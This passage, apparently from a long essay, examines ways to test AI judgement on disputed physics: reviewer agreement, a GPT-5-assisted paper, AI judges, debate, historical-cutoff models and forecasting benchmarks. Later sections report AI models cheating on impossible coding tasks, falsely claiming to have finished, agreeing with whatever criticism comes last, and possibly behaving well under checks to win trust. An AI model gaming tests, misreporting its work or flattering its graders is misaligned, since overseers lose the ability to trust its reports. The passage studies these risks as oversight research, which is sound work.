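Reviewers often disagree even when a field has no obvious camps. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each accept 30% of papers at random. They will agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the papers. A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree.

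In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal peer review and found an average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.17. At that level, two reviewers who each accept 30% of papers would agree on about 65% of them, compared with 58% if each accepted 30% at random.

Whole committees do somewhat better. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. If the committees had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so kappa was roughly 0.34. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

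Much of this disagreement is probably noise from hurried reading, gaps in knowledge or differences in taste. Averaging more reviewers' judgments reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a difference between camps, because each new reviewer applies one camp's standards.

### The paper with an idea from GPT-5

In 2025, the peer-reviewed journal *Physics Letters B* accepted a paper by Steve Hsu of Michigan State University. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu wrote that the paper's main idea had come from GPT-5, and that he thought this was a first for a research article in theoretical physics. One AI model proposed steps and another checked them. But in the journal paper's acknowledgements, Hsu described a smaller role for the models, saying he used them mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work.

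In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) asked whether nonlinear quantum mechanics is compatible with relativity. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the rule for how a quantum state changes (the Hamiltonian) doesn't depend on the state. In the nonlinear theories that the physicist Steven Weinberg explored in 1989, it does.

Observers who move relative to each other divide spacetime into successive moments in different ways, and a relativistic theory has to give the same results for all of them. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation describes what happens to a quantum state when one of these moments is pushed forward at a single point. If no light signal can travel between points *x* and *y*, then pushing forward at *x* and then *y* must give the same result as *y* and then *x*. For a theory with an extra, state-dependent term *N*, this requires

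[*H*(*x*) + *N*ₓ, *H*(*y*) + *N*ᵧ] + *iħ*(δᵧ*N*ₓ − δₓ*N*ᵧ) = 0

Here *H* is the ordinary Hamiltonian at each point, and the square brackets stand for the difference between applying two operations in one order and in the reverse order. The term δᵧ*N*ₓ is the change in *N* at *x* caused by the push at *y*.

Hsu applied this test to three nonlinear theories. Two failed, including one by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran in which the rule at each point depends only on that point's past. Weinberg's local version passed, provided that operations at distant points don't interfere. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would violate this condition, which cast doubt on the local version too.

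The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London responded on his blog, superposer, with *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He first wrote that he had no reason to think the paper was wrong, but that it was unnecessary because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski (the string theorist quoted earlier) had shown 35 years before that nonlinear quantum mechanics allows faster-than-light signals. After reading the paper more closely, he added a more serious objection, that the test doesn't detect nonlinearity at all.

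Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, set out the argument by comparing each of Hsu's theories with a linear counterpart:

| How the Hamiltonian works | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Each point depends only on itself | Passes | Passes |
| Each point depends on distant points | Fails | Fails |
| Each point depends on points in its past | Fails | Fails |

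The two columns are identical, so the test's result depends on whether a theory is local, not on whether it is linear. The test also passes the local nonlinear theory that Gisin and Polchinski had ruled out. Their argument uses two entangled particles whose spins are always opposite. Suppose the rule for Bob's particle depends on its average spin, which is zero until Alice measures her particle. If she finds "up", the average for Bob's particle becomes −1 and its rule changes immediately, however far apart the particles are. Hsu's test doesn't include a measurement on an entangled pair, so it can't detect this.

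Hsu replied under the blog post that Kaplan and Rajendran believe their theory escapes the Gisin–Polchinski argument, but it fails his conditions, so the conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He added that physicists were still proposing theories of this kind and that the question deserved a closer look. His reply is a reasonable defence of the topic, but it doesn't explain why the test passes a theory it should reject.

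### Experts who marked it differently

Other physicists judged the paper differently. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, called the central idea neat and said he would have been quite impressed if a graduate student had come up with it. He thought the most important result was the failure of the Kaplan–Rajendran theory. But he found the argument about Weinberg's version inconclusive, and noted that GPT-5 had been given a strong hint about where to look. He also pointed to a 1999 paper by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, which suggests that the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation isn't well defined. Hsu answered that their result concerns evolution over long stretches, not the small steps he had used. Kajuri asked Varadarajan, who said the small steps were ill-defined as well.

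Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, accepted Hsu's condition as the right test of whether the equation is compatible with relativity, but calculated that a local nonlinear theory passes it. Hsu had argued that state-dependent evolution isn't unitary in the usual sense and so might not keep distant operations from interfering. Diósi replied that once the starting state is fixed, the evolution acts on the fields as an ordinary unitary operator, which does keep distant operations from interfering. In *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, Diósi (2026) later proved a more general version of this result and illustrated it with exactly solvable examples.

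Oppenheim and Diósi both reject Hsu's argument but disagree about his conclusion. Oppenheim agrees that nonlinear theories of this kind violate relativity, although he thinks Hsu's test doesn't show it. Diósi thinks the equation is compatible with relativity, and that faster-than-light signals appear only when someone adds measurements that collapse the quantum state. If a tester had asked them to grade only the conclusion, Oppenheim would have marked it right and Diósi would have marked it wrong.

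Opinion may now be moving against the paper. In November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* called an analysis, apparently Hsu's, "rebutted". It also proposed a theory in which gravity at each point depends on quantum states in that point's past, and argued that this theory satisfies the condition because pushing forward at *y* can't alter anything in the past of *x*. If the same reasoning applies to the Kaplan–Rajendran theory, the result that Kajuri valued most is also in doubt.

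Publication showed that an editor and the referees found the paper good enough for the journal. Because reviewers often disagree, that is modest evidence that the work is competent and weaker evidence that its central claim is true. Even Oppenheim needed a second look to find the main problem. Publication also can't confirm where the idea came from, so for that we rely on Hsu's account of his exchanges with GPT-5. An AI system's publication record therefore shows that it can satisfy reviewers.

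AI reviewers did no better. Oppenheim reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the error until he prompted them explicitly, after which GPT-5.1 called his challenge "exactly the right one". Newer models may do better, but a tester should be wary of such late agreement and can check it by also giving the model a false criticism. If the model accepts that just as readily, it is only agreeing with the latest criticism it was given.

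### AI judges with and without an answer key

Oppenheim's trial covered a single paper. To measure how well an AI judge works in general, researchers need many answers that they already know are right or wrong, and they must be able to hide that information from the judge. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, collected such answers about solar cells made from perovskite crystals. They used a database of 45,441 experimental devices to compute the correct answers to 755 questions. Six AI systems gave a total of 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three AI judges marked each answer right or wrong.

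With the reference answers, Claude Opus 5.5 was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.982. Without them, its kappa fell to 0.557, even though its verdicts were still correct 84.9% of the time. The difference between these two figures is easier to see with the study's percentages turned into counts for 1,000 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 141 | 63 | 204 |
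| Wrong answers | 88 | 708 | 796 |

The judge is right about 141 + 708 = 849 answers. But a judge that rejected everything unread would be right about 796, because most of the answers were wrong. Chance agreement for a judge that accepts 23% of answers, as this one did, is 0.204 × 0.230 + 0.796 × 0.770, or about 0.66, which gives

κ = (0.849 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.56

The table also shows that 88 of the 229 answers the judge accepted, or 38%, were wrong.

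Giving the judge relevant passages from the literature raised kappa only to 0.576. Many of the questions asked for something like the median efficiency across hundreds of papers, which nobody can check from eight passages. With the passages, the judge marked 20.8% of answers as correct, very close to the true 20.4%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted about as many wrong ones.

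The best of the six systems, which could query the database directly, fooled the judge most easily. Without the reference answers, the judge accepted 46.6% of that system's mistakes and estimated its accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. A number from a database query may look authoritative even when the query was wrong.

Two much smaller judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, had kappas of about 0.1 without the reference answers. Both ranked the worst system first, although it had looked nothing up and got only 4.2% of its answers right. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six systems, one judge ordered 8 correctly and the other 9, about what random guessing would give.

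This was a hard test for a judge, because most of the evidence needed to check an answer was outside the answer. A judge might do better with a derivation, which shows every step. But Han and colleagues had the true answers, so they could measure the judge's errors. On a disputed question, a tester would have only the verdicts and could not tell whether the judge's kappa was closer to the first value or the second.

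AI judges can disagree even when they have reference answers. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) used three judges from different companies to grade answers about laser fusion. Pairs of judges agreed on 59.8% to 76.0% of the rubric points, and on whether an answer contained a critical error in 82.0% to 87.8% of cases. One judge gave full marks to an answer that the other two had capped at 40 for a serious physics mistake. The paper used the median score, so the outlier had no effect. But if two of the three judges had missed the mistake, the median would have reflected their error, just as it reflects the view of the larger camp.

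### Letting two AI systems argue

A judge who can't check an answer alone may be able to check it with help from someone who wants to expose its flaws. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. A judge checking everything would have to check a million claims at the bottom level alone. But if the conclusion is false, at least one of the ten claims directly beneath it must be false or fail to support it. The honest debater points to that claim, the other side defends it with ten more, and the honest debater again picks a false one. After six rounds, they reach a claim small enough for the judge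 to check. Irving and his co-authors showed that, in an idealised mathematical version of debate, a judge with limited computing power can settle a much larger class of problems than by checking a single written proof.

In their first experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing them.

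Later experiments used text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. A Google DeepMind study that year found debate clearly helped when the debaters could see a text the judge couldn't. When everyone had the same information, as on mathematics and science questions, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Rival physicists mostly have the same information too, so the mixed results are probably the better guide to their disputes.

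In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues came closer to a real controversy by having AI systems debate claims about COVID-19 before judges with strong opinions. Debate improved the judges' accuracy by about 10% overall compared with a single adviser. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 5% for sceptical ones. The researchers could measure accuracy only because these claims had accepted answers.

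### Flaws that nobody can find

The argument for debate assumes that the honest side knows which claim is false. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that this assumption can fail. In experiments at OpenAI, some on physics problems, people playing the dishonest debater could build long arguments for a wrong answer. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say where the error was.

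A dishonest debater can make an argument that the honest debater knows is wrong but can't refute. For example, a quick test can prove that a large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, and a random challenge will probably target a true one. The judge could settle this case by running the quick test. There is usually no such test for a long argument about quantum gravity, so a judge who sees every challenge fail may conclude that the argument is sound.

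One response is to stop treating an unrefuted argument as a proof. If an argument needs 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras used a related idea in a method they call prover–estimator debate. One system breaks the argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true, so the second system can express doubt without finding the false step. They proved that an honest strategy can win, but only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. It is hard to know in advance whether an argument about string theory meets this condition.

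A dispute over standards causes a different problem, even if both debaters are honest and no step is hidden. Two AI systems debating whether string theory describes nature might agree on the black-hole calculation and on the lack of experimental confirmation, but disagree about whether a failed search for rival theories makes string theory more credible. In the experiments, the last step was something the judge could look up or recognise, such as a quotation from the story. Here the judge has to estimate how good physicists are at finding alternatives, and Ana and Ben would give different answers after hearing the same debate. The tester can report that the judges split on this step and how each camp voted, but can't use the vote to decide which system was right.

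## Can past disputes and future experiments serve as tests?

A judge's opinion decides a debate about string theory, but new evidence has settled many other scientific disputes. Testers can backtest an AI system on those disputes by training it only on text from before the evidence arrived, or restricting it to such text, and then comparing its judgement with what scientists later found. They can also ask it about unfinished experiments and check its answers once the results are in.

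### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for a backtest. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and then seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*).

This test has a clear target because Einstein's theory gives specific numbers. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory explains (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that Einstein's theory gave this figure with nothing adjusted to fit. The theory also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun bends by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers checked during a 1919 eclipse.

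The bending of starlight is a better test than Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew that the orbit was anomalous long before 1911, and in 1898 the German schoolteacher Paul Gerber published a formula that gives the right figure, though physicists later rejected his argument for it. A model could copy that formula, whereas it would have to work out for itself that starlight bends by twice the Newtonian amount, because Einstein himself was still predicting the Newtonian amount in 1911.

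Nobody has come close. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described experiments to it, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. By Hla's account, it once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

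The largest model of this kind in early 2026 was talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test whether a model could rediscover general relativity, but early enough to test many later discoveries. The tests so far have been easier than that. *Introducing talkie* measures how improbable descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under the model, and finds that they were more improbable for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. When the model was given a few example computer programs and asked for new ones, it succeeded only with single lines and small changes to the examples. Asked whether a second world war was coming, the model's answer was no, according to The Decoder's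 *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, though it listed some places where fighting might start.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several more of these models, including the Ranke-4B family from 2025, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. All are small by today's standards, so their failures are weak evidence of what a modern system could do with the same knowledge. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A test limited to 1911 knowledge may therefore have to use a model that is years behind the best ones.

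In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues test a modern model by rewriting landmark results as puzzles without the field's usual terms and asking the model to solve them. The weakness is that a model that has read thousands of explanations of a discovery may still recognise it.

Whichever method testers choose, they should ask the AI for its theory as well as its numerical predictions. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many imaginary planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

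### Later knowledge and hindsight

A backtest is only fair if the system wasn't trained on text that reveals the outcome. An earlier version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the current version still has a little information about the United Nations. Levine and colleagues blame misdated documents and old books with later introductions or footnotes. They also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages can insert modern facts. Hla had a similar problem with one of his models. Its description, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says that the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900.

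*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that anything written after the date of the question can carry traces of what happened next. These traces can leak the answer without mentioning it. Before 1905, for example, most physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. A misdated textbook from 1920 that never mentions the ether would give a model a strong hint that physicists later abandoned the idea.

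In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) recommend measuring leakage by comparing a suspect model with one that can't know the outcome, on the same questions. Checking whether the suspect model beats random guessing isn't enough, because a model can do that without knowing the answers. They asked models about past economic growth, giving them only the date. Models trained only on earlier text still ranked a better outcome above a worse one up to 64% of the time, because some eras are generally better than others.

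The person who writes the question also knows the outcome, and the wording can hint at it. Hla's elevator is an extreme case, because it was one of the main ideas that led Einstein to general relativity. Even mentioning Mercury is a hint. In 1911 the Moon was also straying from its predicted path, and the cause turned out to be the Earth's slightly uneven rotation. A fairer question would describe both problems and ask the system which one needs a new theory of gravity.

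Testers can only use disputes that have ended, which are the ones where somebody found decisive evidence. A system might do well on these because good clues were already available, and string theory may have no such clues.

### Do language models just repeat the consensus?

Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a physics conference in March 2026, said that language models "generate the consensus response to hard questions". He added that physicists do their best work when they give a different answer, which he thinks AI cannot do (Chua 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* similarly claims that a model can predict future breakthroughs only by repeating or combining researchers' predictions.

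The strong version of Ginsberg's claim looks wrong. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But mathematicians can check a disproof, so this result doesn't show how a model would judge a dispute while the evidence is incomplete. In the experiment by Zeevi and colleagues, Claude often preferred the explanation biologists would expect over the one that fitted more findings, which suggests that Ginsberg may be partly right about such cases.

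A backtest could settle more of this if testers choose the disputes carefully. The ether seems a poor choice because no decisive experiment ended that dispute. An experiment in 1887 failed to detect the ether, but Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how many physicists kept it anyway, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. The final version of Lorentz's theory predicts the same measurements as Einstein's special relativity, so physicists gave up the ether for other reasons.

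Continental drift would be a cleaner test for a model trained only on text up to 1930. Alfred Wegener had argued that the continents move. Most geologists in the English-speaking world rejected the idea, but evidence from the sea floor later confirmed it. The test also needs a case where the majority was right. In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller reported that he had detected the ether after all. Most physicists didn't believe him, and a later analysis traced his signal to changes in temperature.

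| Imaginary system | Do the continents move? | Did Miller detect the ether? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the majority view | No | No | 1 of 2 |
| Always backs the minority | Yes | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Judges the evidence well | Yes | No | 2 of 2 |

If the tester had used only continental drift, a system that always backs the minority would have looked as good as one with real judgement. A serious test would need dozens of disputes, with the majority right about as often as it is in scientific disputes generally. Nobody knows exactly how often that is, and famous cases are a bad guide because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right.

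### Predicting results before publication

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing models on a recent discovery that they shouldn't know about yet. This lets testers use modern systems, and researchers have tried this approach with ordinary experimental results.

An early example was BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and had people write a second version of each with a different but plausible result. They asked neuroscientists to pick the real one. For language models, they counted the version whose text the model predicted better as its choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts who knew most about each topic reached only 66.2%.

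Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. But scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and often choose the opening sentences to lead up to it. A model could identify which ending fits the opening better without being able to predict the result from the experiment's design alone.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this help. Experts described the set-ups of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and wrote 405 questions about the results. Some were multiple choice, but others required a number or an explanation, so the scores aren't comparable with BrainBench's. Models got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%.

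The experts were much better than the models at judging when their predictions would be right. They correctly predicted about 5% of the outcomes they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the outcome. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' confident predictions, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip.

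Tests like this go out of date. All the experiments in SciPredict were published after March 2025, but the training data of a model with an August 2025 cutoff could include some of the papers.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 359 physics papers. For advances after its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the method that had worked from a list 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". On average, it also predicted that advances would happen 9.5 months later than they did.

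Part of this may be due to how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. They began with published successes and altered some to make false claims, so about 43% of the predictions came true. Very few predictions that specific come true in real life. In one example, GPT-5.4 rejected a real finding about opioid drugs partly because such an exact result was unlikely to appear in time. That reasoning is sensible, but it led to a wrong answer on this test. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes" overall. The late dates have a similar problem. Every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026, so anyone who reasonably allowed for some taking ten years would look too pessimistic.

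Wu and colleagues also wrote questions about events that hadn't happened yet, which rules out both memory and this kind of selection. One was when AI systems would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using computers. They reached it in May 2026, earlier than all the models predicted.

### Scoring a forecast

Testers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, (*P* − *Y*)², where *P* is the probability the forecaster gave and *Y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

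For example, Mara says there is a 70% chance that DESI, the galaxy-mapping project, will report by the end of 2028 that dark energy changes over time, at physicists' usual threshold for a discovery (5 sigma). Leo says the chance is 40%.

| Outcome | Mara (70%) | Leo (40%) | Someone who says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI reports it | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| DESI doesn't | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Mara can't improve her expected score by exaggerating her confidence. If she is 70% confident and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

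One result doesn't show who is the better forecaster. Even if the 70% forecast is exactly right, Leo has a 30% chance of winning this question. He would still have about a 15% chance of the better average over ten similar but independent questions, and less than a 2% chance over 40. Fundamental physics rarely produces 40 comparable results in a decade.

The question should name the data as well as the threshold, because the strength of DESI's 2025 hints ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma depending on which supernova catalogue the analysts combined with its data.

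### Rivals who agree on the test first

Mara and Leo might agree on who won but still disagree about what the result means for dark energy. In an adversarial collaboration, rival scientists try to prevent this by designing an experiment together and writing down in advance which results would count against each side.

The Cogitate Consortium did this for two theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Researchers who belonged to neither camp showed pictures of faces, objects and letters to 256 people for between half a second and a second and a half. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. The two camps had predicted different patterns:

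| | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about the picture? | At the back | Also at the front | Both, but the front lacked some details |
| What happens while the picture is visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it vanishes | Lasting activity at the back, and mostly no response at the front when the picture vanished |
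| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Front and back, briefly | Some synchrony between front and back, but no lasting synchrony at the back |

Some of each theory's predictions were right, but others that its own supporters had approved were wrong. Neither camp gave up its theory. A supporter of global workspace theory can say that people had stopped paying attention to the picture before it vanished, and a supporter of integrated information theory can say that the electrodes covered too little of the back of the brain. Critics objected that the experiment never tested integrated information theory's central claim, which is about what consciousness is rather than where in the brain it happens. In 2025 they argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that this claim is unscientific, and the theory's supporters replied in the same journal.

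The collaboration would still have been useful for testing an AI system. Before the results came out, a tester could have asked the system to give a probability for each prediction in the table, then scored its answers against outcomes that both camps had agreed to accept. This would have measured how well the system predicts brain recordings, but not whether it was right about which theory is true.

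### What string theory has to offer

String theory provides far fewer results to predict, because its most distinctive effects occur at the Planck length. Testers have to look for indirect evidence.

Some string theorists have proposed observations that could test the theory. If Vafa's conjecture is right, dark energy must change over time. In 2022 Miguel Montero, Vafa and Irene Valenzuela suggested that one extra dimension could be about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which would change the strength of gravity over such distances. Experimenters have confirmed Newton's law down to about a twentieth of a millimetre, so they would need to test it at distances roughly 50 times shorter. In 2025 Matthew Baumgart and colleagues described a family of five related particles that they believe string theory cannot produce. Finding this family in a collider would be strong evidence against string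 theory.

A system's forecasts about these experiments would reveal little about its judgement of string theory. Few physicists on either side expect to find the five particles. If a supporter gives a 0.1% chance of finding them and a critic gives 1%, and nobody finds them, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the two may disagree completely about the theory.

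Physicists could learn more from these experiments by recording beforehand how strongly string theory predicts each result. Rovelli and Polchinski might then have argued less when the Large Hadron Collider found no supersymmetric partners. But finding nothing may still barely change anyone's belief. Suppose both camps agreed that string theory gives only a 1% chance of an extra dimension large enough to detect, and that no other theory allows one. Finding one would convince almost everyone, but ten years of finding nothing should only lower a 50% belief in string theory to 49.7%.

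## Does skill on settled questions carry over to disputed ones?

String theory offers few results to predict, so a tester might argue indirectly that if an AI system is right nearly every time physicists can check it, perhaps they should also trust it when they can't. People often reason this way about each other, as when they trust a mechanic who has fixed their car before.

For an AI system, the argument needs all of these to be true:

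- The disputed question calls for the same abilities as the questions people can check. Someone can be good at calculating and bad at weighing evidence.
- The system tries to be accurate on both. It might work carefully where it expects a check and carelessly elsewhere.
- Training didn't reward the system for merely convincing its graders. The surest way to convince a good grader about a calculation is to get it right, but on a disputed question it may be enough to sound confident or agree with the grader.

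Two systems could both score 98% on calculations and differ in all these respects, so the score can't establish any of them.

### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about extending trust in stages. He distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you could study its claims or look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. The harder the work is to judge directly, the more you depend on knowing the process. With an AI system, that means knowing how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

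A simple example uses physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two. Researchers train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

In his larger plan for safety research, Carlsmith would first automate the experimental part, because people can check it, and then use the automated researchers to find better ways of supervising conceptual research. He argues that this isn't circular, and compares it to building an AI system that can do physics, which wouldn't require people to do a lot of physics themselves.

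Carlsmith suggests an experiment in string theory. Developers would keep recent results out of a system's training data, then ask physicists who don't know the subject to reproduce those results with the system's help. If the physicists usually succeeded, this would show that people can get reliable work from a system in a field they can't judge themselves. Another experiment would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps readers find the ones they had missed. Carlsmith concedes that such experiments are harder in philosophy, but he thinks philosophers agree often enough about narrow points, such as whether an objection is forceful, for the experiments to work.

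He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new string theory research, even if AI systems broke it into small tasks or debated it for them. He thinks specialists might also be unable to judge research far beyond human ability. He adds that a deceptive system could behave well on level 2 to gain people's trust on level 3.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are less confident. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated safety research could produce a badly misleading overall assessment of a new AI system even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

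Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A "fuzzy" task has no such criteria, but it may still be easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is itself systematically wrong. One of their examples is the nineteenth-century belief in the ether. If developers had trained a system to satisfy the physicists of that time, it would probably have learned to defend the ether.

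Training can also hide the problem. Suppose a system makes 100 errors that reviewers notice and 100 that they don't. Training the system to fix what the reviewers report might remove the first 100 and leave the rest. The reviewers would then find nothing wrong, although half the errors remained.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might write a test for hidden scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", so the system being tested could work out what the test is for.

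Even good studies can lead to a bad conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose you give a claim a 50% chance of being true, and ten AI-written studies then support it. Each study was certain to support the claim if true and had a 50% chance of supporting it if false. If the studies are independent, all ten would support a false claim only one time in 1,024, so the probability that the claim is true rises to 99.9%.

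Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same mistaken assumption, which would make them support the claim whether or not it is true. The chance of ten studies supporting a false claim is now

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101

and your belief should rise only to 1/(1 + 0.101), or about 91%. The chance that the claim is false is more than 90 times higher than you would have thought if you had treated the studies as independent.

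### What experiments support

The best-supported part of this argument is that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong, and the more accurate models agreed more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

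Shared mistakes can weaken a majority vote among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Testers could check the answers to these questions. On a disputed question, they couldn't tell whether models that agreed were all making the same mistake.

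Some evidence also suggests that AI systems will settle for appearing to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

Their other premises are mostly predictions that errors will become harder to spot as tasks get harder, and that some safety research may eventually depend on arguments no human can follow. These predictions are plausible but difficult to test, because researchers can't count errors that nobody has found.

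Bowkis and colleagues propose remedies that would make some of this testable. Researchers could use tasks where they know the answer but the people supervising the AI system don't, such as tasks only an expert can judge or research finished after the system's training data ends. One team could have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. Bowkis and colleagues also want supervision methods that track shared assumptions, and tests of whether AI systems can combine evidence that isn't independent.

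Several of these experiments closely resemble Carlsmith's. He and the institute's researchers largely agree about what to study, but he is more hopeful about the results.

### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

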